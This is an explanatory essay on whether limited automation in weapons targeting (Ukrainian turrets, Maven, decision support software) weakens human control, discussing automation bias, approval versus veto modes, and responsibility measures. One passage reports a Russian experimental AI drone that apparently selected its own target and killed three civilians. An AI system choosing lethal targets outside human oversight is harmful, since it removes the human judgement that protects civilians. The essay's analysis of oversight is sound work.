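# Does limited automation in weapons decisions undermine human control?

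## The parts of a decision to fire that machines perform

Weapons that find and attack targets without human involvement are still rare. Systems that split the decision to fire between a person and a machine are far more common. Software picks an object out of a video feed, labels it, ranks it against other objects or recommends a weapon to use on it, and a person then decides whether to attack. The machine's role is limited in that it contributes to the decision to fire but does not fire by itself. Armed forces say this arrangement leaves people in charge. Critics reply that even this limited role can weaken human control, meaning a person's ability to make an informed decision on the use of force and to have that decision take effect.

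A gun turret that Ukraine uses against Russian drones is one of the simplest examples. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced it on 9 May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* says that the turret detects an enemy drone, tracks it and calculates its flight path, and the operator confirms the engagement with one press of a button. Soldiers of the K-2 Brigade were the first to use it in combat. Its targets include drones that trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link, which have to be shot down because jamming doesn't affect them.

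By the time the operator responds, the turret has already found the drone and calculated where it is heading, so the operator only has to approve or refuse the shot. The operator is free to refuse, but much of what the operator knows about the object probably comes from the same machine that recommends firing, and the drone is approaching fast. The operator officially makes the decision, and so has formal authority. Whether the operator also has effective authority, the power to determine the outcome in practice, depends on what happens when the operator's judgment differs from the machine's recommendation.

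### Four stages

A widely used way to divide up such a decision comes from general research on automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the levels can differ within one system, so a weapon's automation has to be described separately for each kind of work. The researchers also warned that automation changes the work left to people as well as replacing some of it, and that designers should judge it first by how it affects the performance of the people using it.

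Machines can gather the information used in a decision to fire. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the company Palantir, drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Such software can save a lot of time. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the programme behind Maven, recalled that people previously spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and about 3 percent analysing it. But a commander who works from a single screen sees only what reaches that screen, so a machine that selects the feeds has already had some influence on the decision.

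Interpreting means identifying what appears in the feed, for example by labeling a shape as a vehicle and that vehicle as a rocket launcher. In Maven, computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. Analysts are supposed to check the labels.

Choosing means deciding which identified target to hit first and with which weapon. The Korea Times' *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (2026) describes a South Korean army exercise in October 2026 that rehearsed this step. A reconnaissance drone identified a simulated enemy position, an AI system recommended which weapon to use, officers reviewed the recommendation, and a battalion commander gave the order to fire a 120-millimetre mortar. In principle, a recommendation differs from a label because it concerns what someone ought to do, but the distinction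 is thin in practice, since a yellow box that means "potential target" already comes close to suggesting an attack.

Some machines only carry out the attack, after people have chosen the target. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) documents such a strike near the occupied village of Borysivka, on the Russian border. Russian jamming had defeated two earlier attacks on a warehouse where an enemy drone team seemed to be hiding. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter that can fly its last stretch alone. His navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa then flipped a switch, and the drone hit the wall even though it lost its connection on the way down.

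The same drone, the Bumblebee, can also use AI to identify targets "which the human operator then chooses from", a source close to the manufacturer told the defence publisher Janes (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). Which stages a machine performed in a given attack therefore depends on how the crew used the weapon, and can't be determined from the weapon's name alone.

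The amount of automation doesn't determine whether a person controls the decision to fire, either. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions* covers an interceptor drone that, according to Fedorov, automates 95 percent of the work of shooting down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone. The operator watches the targets move, selects one and orders the strike. The interceptor then flies there, identifies the Shahed and locks on. Both the interceptor and the turret leave the person very little to do, but the interceptor's operator picks the target, while the turret's operator approves one that the machine has picked. The interceptor's operator still relies on machines to display the moving targets. If what matters is who exercises judgment, which tasks are left to the person matters far more than how much of the work is automated.

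Much of the current worry concerns software that does some of the interpretation and choice but does not control a weapon. A decision support system is software that gives information or advice to a person who makes the decision. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes how targeting systems of this kind combine intelligence from many sources, then nominate and prioritise targets. It also argues that earlier inventions mostly gave armies more speed, accuracy or scale after a human had decided what to hit, whereas AI now reaches the decision itself. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the article also acknowledges that radar changed how people recognise targets and that automated air defences have long completed engagements alone, within limits that humans set in advance. But the contrast does help explain why a guided missile bothers people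 less than a target list, which is produced before a human has judged what to hit.

### Approval, veto and the "loop"

Systems also differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. In approval mode the machine does not fire until the operator agrees, while in veto mode it fires unless the operator stops it in time. Military writers often call these "management by consent" and "management by exception". Both terms appear in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power.

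An attentive operator with plenty of time would get the same result in approval mode and veto mode, but operators are often tired or busy with another screen. If they are inattentive in approval mode, a real threat may get through, whereas in veto mode the weapon fires at whatever the machine has selected. The machine's role in veto mode can therefore only just be called limited. JAPCC favours approval mode because it forces the operator to stay engaged, but makes an exception for situations that leave almost no time to react. ICRAC, an international committee of academics who want limits on robotic weapons, goes further in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* and rejects designs that give a person only a short time to veto. It argues that the time pressure leads operators to suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence.

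Public debate mostly uses different terms, which refer to a loop that runs from sensing to shooting. The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, gives the usual definitions. With a human "in the loop", a system can select targets but applies force only with human authorisation. With a human "on the loop", it selects targets and applies force without authorisation, but a person supervises and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", there is no authorisation, supervision or intervention. Approval mode is thus a form of in-the-loop control, and veto mode a form of on-the-loop control.

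"On the loop" can describe very different kinds of supervision, however. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition in which robots select targets and deliver force "under the oversight of a human operator" who can override them. That definition would cover both an operator whose console announces each shot ten seconds ahead and a supervisor who can switch the whole system off but learns of individual shots only afterwards.

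A Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system may have operated with humans out of the loop on 6 July 2026, when it exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage believe it picked its own target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays an American newspaper's investigation.

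The turret is nothing like that. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) points out that a weapon is not autonomous per se if it uses machine learning to detect and define a target but leaves the decision to an operator. Only some of its functions have a degree of autonomy. A rule aimed only at autonomous weapons could therefore not cover the turret and most targeting software, however little their operators contribute.

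### Trusting the machine too much or too little

The main reason to suspect that a person's approval may be worth little is automation bias, which means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, the turret marks a friendly drone as hostile, and the operator presses the button without looking at the markings on the wing. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, an attack drone flies past in plain view, but the operator does nothing because the turret does not react. JAPCC attributes the bias to people's habit of supervising automated systems in whatever way takes the least mental effort, and to their tendency to believe that the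 system is better at analysis than they are.

Relying on a machine is a mistake only when the operator trusts it more than its accuracy warrants. If a machine identifies drones correctly 98 times in 100 and an unaided operator does so 90 times, an operator who knows nothing else about a particular drone should accept the machine's identification. Overruling it on a hunch will usually make things worse. We therefore can't judge from a long run of approvals alone whether an operator is careless, because a careful operator with a very good machine could produce the same record. We can distinguish the two only by looking at cases in which the machine was wrong and the operator had some means of noticing.

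The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice they should have followed. It can start after they see a machine make a mistake, since trust in a machine drops quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. Puscas treats over-trust and under-trust as risks of working with autonomous systems and thinks machine learning makes both worse.

Operators sometimes refuse to act on a machine's output for reasons other than aversion. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declined to report the alert as a confirmed strike because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches, according to Arab News. Petrov had a reason that did not come from the machine, and he had time to think of it. An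 operator with neither can still refuse, but would be guessing.

### What the law requires of the person who decides

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to AI-enabled weapons as it does to any others, and three of its principles set standards for whoever orders an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require them to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is the wrong one.

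These duties require little of the turret's operator, because nobody sits inside an attack drone, but they apply fully to a commander looking at a building marked with a yellow box. Software can help with some of them, and a good classifier may verify a target better than a tired analyst does. Proportionality is harder to hand over, because it means weighing civilian lives against military advantage. ICRAC raises a further problem with veto mode, which is that the weapon attacks by default unless someone objects, even though the law presumes civilian status when there is doubt.

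*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may enter the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) shows that the Pentagon's directive on such weapons does not require a human in the loop, although many officials and commentators believe that American policy does.

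### Why the question matters in 2026

Militaries now routinely use software that proposes targets. CSIS estimates that Maven, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, has roughly 80,000 users. In Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief, the Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and humans validate the targets. That maximum works out to one every 50 seconds, day and night. Many people share the work, so no one reviewer is necessarily rushed, but the rate gives some idea of how much checking human validation requires.

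Officials often promise that humans make the decisions. Lyngaas reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but he also praised tools that cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

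Both statements may well accurately describe who gives the order. But Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information or the time to challenge what the system recommends.

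## What it means for authority to shift to a machine

People who say that authority has shifted to a targeting program usually mean that its answer now tends to prevail, even though the rules still leave the decision to a person. The program holds no rank and cannot lawfully take command. Whether such a shift has happened in a given unit is a question of fact, but the shift is easy to confuse with other changes that often accompany it, such as a loss of control.

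### Formal and effective authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a well-known economics paper, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from "real" authority, the effective control over decisions. The paper is about companies, where shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp whatever projects the divisions propose.

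A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows little about the options, she does better to accept a well-informed proposal than to choose blindly, as long as the two want roughly similar things. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks her own favourite, so the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If a commander has time to look properly into only one target in ten, and the software always has a proposal, the commander relies on the software for the other nine. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and the commander may be acting sensibly by accepting the proposals.

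Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that give subordinates more real authority, and both are common in war. The comparison with software is imperfect because the subordinates they describe have private interests and may push their own projects. A program has no such interests, although its recommendations can reflect the preferences of the people who built it.

Official statements about targeting mostly concern formal authority. The US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, keeps commanders as the final approval authority, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. That establishes who must approve, but not what the approval is based on. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A commander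 could have had the same right of approval in both cases while relying on the work of a hundredth as many people in the later one.

### Influence, control and responsibility

Influence is much broader than authority. A weather report influences a decision to fire, and so does the order in which targets appear on a screen. Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that algorithms increasingly determine which information commanders see and which options look feasible, even where commanders keep formal authority. Most influence of this kind leaves the person free to reach a different conclusion. But if software filters the evidence so heavily that the person never has a reason to disagree, it has in effect determined the outcome without any visible disagreement.

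Human control depends on what the person can know and do. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) is about research laboratories, but its test for human approval also applies well to weapons decisions. It counts approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and any objections, request further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it up the chain. A person can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. If smoke covers the camera, the operator can no longer make an informed decision, but no authority has passed to the machine.

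In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, the engineers Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish two of the several meanings of responsibility. Role responsibility covers the duties that a person must answer for. Causal responsibility is how much the person contributed to the outcome. An operator can have full role responsibility but very little causal responsibility, and may still be legally liable when something goes wrong.

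Suppose an artillery officer approves ten strikes in a ten-hour shift. She reads a page of analysis on each and phones the analysts when something looks odd. The army then gives her software that proposes 200 strikes per shift, each with a one-line label. Her orders and her liability for a bad strike stay the same, but she now has three minutes for each decision instead of an hour. Her control has fallen, and some of her effective authority has probably shifted to the software. Formal authority can also move without effective authority, as when the army gives the right of approval to a colonel who signs everything she sends him.

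The officer's case is another reason not to judge a machine's authority by its level of automation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, equates authority with automation and places systems that offer options for humans to accept or reject at the lower end of both. Her new software would be placed there no matter how rarely she rejected an option.

### A thousand decisions

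An invented example shows how differently the same record can look. An operator examines 1,000 objects and writes down "fire" or "hold" for each before seeing the machine's recommendation. The two answers match in 900 cases and differ in 100. After seeing each recommendation, the operator makes the final decision, and adopts the machine's answer in 60 of the 100 cases where the two differed.

A human approved every strike, so formal authority never shifted to the machine. When the operator and the machine disagreed, the machine's answer prevailed 60 percent of the time. Its advice changed what the unit did in 6 percent of all cases. If half of the 60 switches went from "hold" to "fire", the advice led to 30 strikes that the operator would not otherwise have made.

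A low share of changed outcomes is weak evidence that an operator is independent. An operator who always deferred to the machine would still have changed only 100 answers out of 1,000, because their initial answers matched in the other 900. The 60 percent figure doesn't show whether the operator or the machine was right. If the machine was right in 55 of the 60 switches, the operator avoided 55 errors and made five new ones. The figure also doesn't show why the operator switched. The recommendation may prompt one operator to look at the image again, notice a launch tube and decide on that basis. Another may simply assume that the machine is more likely to be right. Only the second operator has handed over the decision in any serious sense, so this happened in at most 60 percent of the disputes.

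Both figures depend on the answers that the operator wrote down beforehand. If the recommendation is on the screen from the start, like Maven's yellow boxes, there may never be a separate first answer. All that remains is a list of final decisions, of which 960 match the machine and 40 do not. Very different operators could have produced that list:

| Cases where the operator alone would have disagreed | Cases where the operator went along with the machine anyway | Disputes the machine settled | Outcomes the machine changed |
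|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 6% |
| 460 | 420 | 91% | 42% |

The final decisions look the same for the operator who never gave way and the one who gave way 420 times. Asking them afterwards is unlikely to reveal the difference, because someone who has seen the machine's advice may not be able to say what they would have thought without it. Researchers can estimate the machine's average effect on a group by having comparable operators judge the same objects without it, but they can't establish this way what a particular operator would have decided about a particular building.

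### Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model (ResQu) does not need a first answer. It instead measures how well an outsider could predict the person's decisions from the machine's output alone. If the prediction is perfect, the person has added nothing of their own.

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a decision X with possible outcomes x, the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A decision that could equally well be "fire" or "hold" has an entropy of one bit, and a decision that always goes the same way has an entropy of zero. If Y is the machine's classification, then H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once we know Y. For a weapon whose operator has the final word, the human share is:

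**Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)**

The result is 0 if the machine's classification completely determines the decision, and 1 if the two are statistically independent.

Suppose the machine recommended firing in 500 of the thousand decisions, and that the disagreements and the switches were split evenly between "fire" and "hold". An outsider who doesn't know the recommendation has one bit of uncertainty about each decision. Knowing it lets the outsider predict the decision correctly 96 percent of the time, which leaves about 0.24 bits. The human share is therefore 24 percent.

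That number measures how much of the person's contribution is unique, which is related to effective authority but isn't the same thing. If the operator had ignored the machine and kept to the first answer every time, 90 percent of the decisions would still have matched the machine's, and the formula would give only 47 percent, even though the machine had no effect. This is because two competent judges looking at the same objects will mostly agree, and the formula counts only the part of the person's decisions that the machine's answers don't already predict.

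The model's main result is that the human share is small when the machine is a much better judge than its operator. Douer and Meyer measure each judge's ability by its sensitivity, the distance between its average readings for targets and for non-targets, measured in standard deviations. In their weapon example, the human share falls below 20 percent when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. The share is this low even though the operator can override every recommendation, because a rational operator with poor information seldom has a good reason to do so.

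When the operator and the machine are equally able, the human share depends on how able they are. It is 40 to 60 percent if both perform well and 60 to 80 percent if both perform poorly, because a poor machine gives the operator little useful information. The share also rises if the machine's designers weigh false alarms and misses very differently from the operator, because the operator then has a reason to distrust even an accurate classification.

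*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested one such pairing in a laboratory. Students sorted rectangles, which represented factory items, into intact and defective by length, with a red or green light as advice. Some students had a hard version of the task, with a sensitivity of 1, and a light with a sensitivity of 2.3. An ideal decision-maker in their position would have a human share of 12 percent, which by the model's arithmetic means going against the light fewer than two times in 100. The students' actual share was 46 percent. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, so they would have done better by always following the light, which shows that a larger human share does not necessarily improve decisions.

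Douer and Meyer conclude that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading, since a person can make the final decision and contribute almost nothing. The model does support the point that making the final decision guarantees little, but it averages over all cases, and in war a few cases matter enormously. An operator might follow the machine 999 times in 1,000 and overrule it once, because the "rocket launcher" it identified is a school bus. Few people would call that operator's presence pointless, but the human share would be about 1 percent under the even split used above.

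The weapon example also assumes that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has a different kind of information, such as a visual image where the machine relies on an electromagnetic signature. An operator who sees only the clip that the machine selected has less to add. The model leaves out time, which is why approval mode and veto mode can get the same score, though they would hardly be equivalent if the operator had only ten seconds to respond.

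A single past decision has no long record to average, so Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose comparing the person's final estimate of the situation with the estimates they would have reached from the machine's information alone and from their own alone. The closer the final estimate is to the machine-only one, the smaller the person's share of responsibility. The person's first answer is again missing, because investigators usually see what a person did, not what the person believed. Douer and Meyer therefore calculate the estimates for an ideal reasoner and add a separate measure of how reasonable the chosen action was.

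### Extending the will or offloading it

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. A system extends a person's will if the person decides what should happen, understands the machine well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and uses it to carry out that decision. A person offloads their will when they stop judging for themselves and defer to the machine's output. Wood thinks it is a mistake to look for control at the moment of firing.

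Wood applies this mainly to weapons that nobody can recall after launch, and argues that even these can be under meaningful human control. His examples include an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving their vehicles. Wood cares about whether people control the rules that the weapon follows, not whether they control each shot. He worries more about decision support systems, which can't fire. They often present an answer before the human has started to think, and he fears that people who get used to accepting these answers become "cogs in a machine".

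A commander might set limits in advance, allowing the software to propose only rocket launchers, only in a valley that civilians have left and only until dawn, with an operator approving each strike. If she knows what the software tends to mistake for a launcher and has good reason to think the valley is empty, the system carries out her intent. But if she accepted the default settings without knowing what they do, she also offloaded part of the decision, before any strike was proposed. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a commander states an intent, delegates some of the execution to machines within bounds and keeps ultimate authority over the mission. It also notes that the mutual trust officers rely on doesn't apply to machines, so the commander has to develop confidence in the machine instead.

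Good limits can also go out of date. A family might return to the valley at three in the morning, while the commander is asleep. The operator may be the only person able to notice, so the operator's judgment is still needed even if the commander set the limits carefully.

Suppose that operator has a list of 80 proposed strikes to approve in an hour. If he accepts each entry because the software is usually right, he has offloaded his will, even though every strike needs his approval. With the same program, he could instead check the entries against a separate drone feed and a patrol report and remove four of them, in which case the software has extended his search. Wood accepts that not every decision support system leads to offloading and that design and training make a great difference. Experiments are needed to find out how often real operators defer.

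A target list can carry out the commander's will even when the operator acting on it has stopped exercising his own. This poses a problem for Wood's reply to an objection that he raises himself. A senior officer who sets the parameters for a target list and tells juniors to act on it seems to be doing much the same as someone who launches an autonomous weapon within limits. Wood answers that the person launching the weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas with decision support the machine's output comes first and frames the thinking that follows. This describes the junior's position fairly, but it is much less convincing about the senior officer, who may have thought as hard about the limits on the list as a colleague would about the limits on a weapon.

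Wood's approach accounts for the commander's choice of the valley and the hours, which the ResQu formula leaves out. The formula assigns a human share of zero to a weapon that fires with no operator, because the machine's output completely determines the outcome. Yet the commander's choice may have mattered more than anything an operator could have done.

### Designers, commanders and vendors

If more than one person's will can shape a strike, some of the authority an operator loses may go to other people rather than to the machine. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that agency, the ability to make choices and act, is distributed between people and machines and emerges from their interaction. Programmers build their own choices into the software, and people label the data it learns from. One system may also use the output of another,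 with different staff working on each.

In the example of the thousand decisions, it isn't obvious who won the 60 disputes. It may have been the people who decided how closely an object must resemble a launcher before the software recommends firing. It may also have been a commander who told operators to approve every recommendation unless they had firm evidence against it. In that case, the operators deferred because of an order and would have deferred to a human analyst too, so authority moved up the chain of command through the software.

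Authority can also shift from the armed forces to a vendor. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied companies that use commercial language models for management decisions and describes "stacked delegation", in which a company delegates judgment to a model whose possible recommendations the vendor has already limited. Managers can't remove those limits by rewording their prompts, but they remain accountable. Park compared an open-weight model before and after the vendor's value training and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. The finding applies best to targeting tools built on a vendor's language model, and less well to programs that detect vehicles. An army may also be able to demand more from its suppliers than a company can.

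Bode warns that the person at the end of such a chain can become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone blamed for an outcome they had little power to affect. Among other steps, Bode suggests that armed forces place each of their practices on a spectrum from human to machine agency and watch which way they move. The spectrum has no units, so two analysts could place the same practice at different points. It also covers only the balance between human and machine, so by itself it doesn't show whether an operator has lost authority to a commander or to a vendor. That difference matters for control because a commander may know who is in the target area, while an engineer who set the software's parameters two years ago does not.

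## The argument that even a small automated role undermines control

Critics of targeting software think that a person's approval can be worthless as a safeguard even when the machine only labels or recommends targets. Their argument has five premises:

1. When a machine recommends a target, the recommendation becomes the default.
2. The operator often lacks the time or the independent information to check it.
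3. An operator who overrules the machine has to justify doing so, while an operator who agrees with it does not.
4. The operator's approval therefore stops being an independent judgement.
5. Human control over an attack requires an independent human judgement.

If all five premises are true, even a limited automated role undermines human control. Most critics defend one or two of them and largely take the others for granted.

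The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who wrote ICRAC's guidelines, makes the psychological case for the first premise. He distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning, which is enough for riding a bicycle, from slower, deliberate reasoning, which people need for a diplomatic decision. Automatic reasoning starts first and tends to accept whatever answer it is given, so an operator who relies on it alone will very probably accept a target that a computer suggests. It also builds a story from incomplete evidence, as in Sharkey's example of someone who sees people loading muck rakes onto a truck and concludes that they are loading rifles. Deliberate reasoning can correct such mistakes, but it takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

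Two scholars of international law, Bo and Dorsey (2024), are also mainly concerned with speed. They argue in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that when software nominates many targets very quickly from complex data, human judgement may become impossible or, in practice, meaningless. They cite a report that Israel's Gospel system can generate more than 100 targets a day, whereas the army used to generate 50 a year. Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that lack of knowledge matters as well as lack of time. She writes mainly about autonomous weapons, but includes systems in which a person still approves the attack. She concludes that their operators have a "diminished role" because they tend to trust the computer, can't see how it reached its answer and have little time to find out.

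The third premise is about institutions. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out that disagreeing with a recommendation becomes harder when operators have to write a long justification for doing so. The machine's output then becomes the standard against which people have to defend their own judgement.

The usual source for the fourth premise is Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she argues that people may give up their sense of responsibility because they feel that the automation is in charge. She calls the resulting psychological distance a "moral buffer". Part of her evidence concerns physical distance rather than automated advice. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 70 percent of people refused to give electric shocks to someone they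 could see, but only 35 percent refused when the person was out of sight. A recommendation on a screen may well increase psychological distance, but Milgram's experiments don't show this. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) similarly warns that over-reliance on automation turns the person into a passive approver.

The fifth premise sets the standard that such an approver fails to meet. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use the law of war, accountability and human dignity to distinguish perfunctory from meaningful human control. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but someone who approves whatever appears on the screen seems a clear case of perfunctory control.

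### A modest claim and a strong one

Some people who use this argument claim only that some effective authority moves to the machine. That modest claim needs little more than the first premise. If the default influences operators at all, they will sometimes fire at something they would have left alone without the recommendation, and in those cases the recommendation has decided the outcome. But an operator can occasionally give way and still be in control, just as a judge whom a barrister persuades still decides the case.

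The strong claim, that the machine's role undermines human control, depends on the fourth and fifth premises. People's tendency to accept a default isn't enough to establish the fourth, because an operator who has ten minutes, a second camera and a commander who doesn't mind refusals can treat the recommendation as a starting point. The strong claim therefore also requires that operators either can't check the recommendation or face consequences for refusing it.

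Operators lack control if they can't check the system's recommendation, because they can't make an informed decision. Even if they can check it, they lack control if they will get into trouble for refusing, because they may then approve an attack knowing that the target is wrong.

The word "independent" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the operator reached a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. If control required that, nobody who took advice before deciding would be in control of the decision, and the fifth premise would be false. A more sensible meaning is that the operator examined the reasons for the strike and would have refused if they were bad. Control plausibly requires this, but critics then have to show that operators stop examining the reasons, which is much harder than showing that the recommendation influenced them.

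The argument also can't establish that a limited automated role always undermines control, because the second premise is only about what operators *often* lack. At most, it applies to the units and systems where operators can't check recommendations or can't realistically refuse them.

### Commanders have always had advisers

It isn't obvious why a machine's advice should undermine human control if human advice doesn't. Generals have taken recommendations from their staffs for centuries, and a trusted intelligence chief's view becomes the default, as a machine's can. People don't conclude from this that generals have lost control of their armies.

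Schwarz replies that people know things about one another that they don't know about software. An operator usually has some idea of a commander's training, preferences and biases. If the commander gave an order that disadvantaged people with darker skin, the operator might know enough to challenge it. The same bias in a machine could come from its training data, where the operator would never see it. Machines can also make mistakes that no human adviser would make. Schwarz mentions a neural network that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but was responding to snow in the background, which was more common in its training pictures of wolves.

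This reply is right that a machine's errors can be strange, but it overstates how well soldiers know their human advisers. A commander may have met the analyst last week. An army can also run a classifier on 10,000 pictures and count how often it mistakes a water tanker for a fuel truck, which it can't do with a human analyst. But the count is valid only for that version of the software and for similar pictures. Schwarz notes that frequent updates and adjustments make it hard for operators to form an accurate idea of how a system behaves. The person who has to approve the strike may therefore not understand how the system behaves, even if its engineers do.

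Volume is probably a bigger difference between software and a human adviser. A staff officer who proposes a target has usually spent some time on it and can answer questions. Software can propose ten more targets while the commander is still reading about the first. The comparison with advisers shows that a default isn't a threat in itself, but that isn't reassuring when the commander has no time to question the recommendation.

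### Operators can be given time and evidence

A recommendation doesn't force anyone to act on it within 20 seconds, so an army could give its operators more time and a second source of information. The second premise would then be false for that army.

Sharkey partly agrees with this argument. The ICRAC guidelines set out five levels of control, from a person who deliberates about a target before any attack to a weapon that attacks with no human involvement. At the second level, a program provides a list of targets and a person chooses from it. Sharkey thinks this could be acceptable if the person has enough time and few enough distractions to consider whether each target is legitimate. He worries more about ranked lists, because people may simply choose the top target.

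Sharkey rejects the third level, at which a program selects a target and a person has to approve it. His evidence is an experiment by Cummings in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight became less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. This is a good reason to worry about the third level but a weak reason to rule it out everywhere, because wrong advice will make people less accurate under almost any arrangement. The case for a ban should depend on how much of the resulting harm people can prevent when they have the means to check the advice. Sharkey's rule would also forbid the Ukrainian turret, whose operator approves shots at uncrewed attack drones.

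The critics' better reply is that armies buy this software largely to act faster than the enemy, so they are likely to spend the time it saves on more targets rather than longer checks. Bo and Dorsey quote an Israeli source who told +972 Magazine, "We work quickly and there is no time to delve deep into the target." The source added that superiors judged the unit by how many targets it generated, a measure by which a slower, more careful reviewer would look worse.

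That reflects how a particular army chose to use its software, and a commander could choose differently. Bo and Dorsey themselves recommend "tactical patience", which means waiting to see and understand more before acting. Evidence may be harder to supply than time. A commander can order an extra ten minutes, but sending a second drone over the target requires having one available.

Jovchevski and colleagues suggest building some of the checking into the software. It could display the evidence against its own recommendation, which they call a "rebutting defeater". A "reflection machine" would instead show the operator questions, such as whether the data could be interpreted another way. They accept that this needs at least a little spare time, and that operators who see too many warnings may start to ignore them. Evidence against a recommendation also isn't very independent if it comes from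 the same sensor. If fog has made a tractor look like a launcher, a second analysis of the same foggy picture may not help much.

### Following a more accurate source is reasonable

If the machine's assessments are usually better than the operator's, it seems fair to ask the operator for a reason when overruling it. On this view, the third premise describes a sensible rule, and operators who follow it act rationally.

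Jovchevski and colleagues accept much of this. They don't think deferring to a machine is wrong in itself, and say it can be rational when the machine is reliably and significantly better at a task that people can't verify. They focus on cases where people do have evidence against the machine's answer, and distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the "weak" kind, people negligently fail to look at contrary evidence that is within easy reach. In the "strong" kind, people have looked at the contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway, treating its judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the machine.

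Jovchevski and colleagues think this deference is bad for the person who defers. They imagine a radiologist who sees a lung nodule with spiky edges in a patient who has smoked for years. She knows both are warning signs and judges the nodule is probably not benign. But the software has classified it as benign, so she sends the patient home. She acts against her own belief, and in that sense she isn't governing herself.

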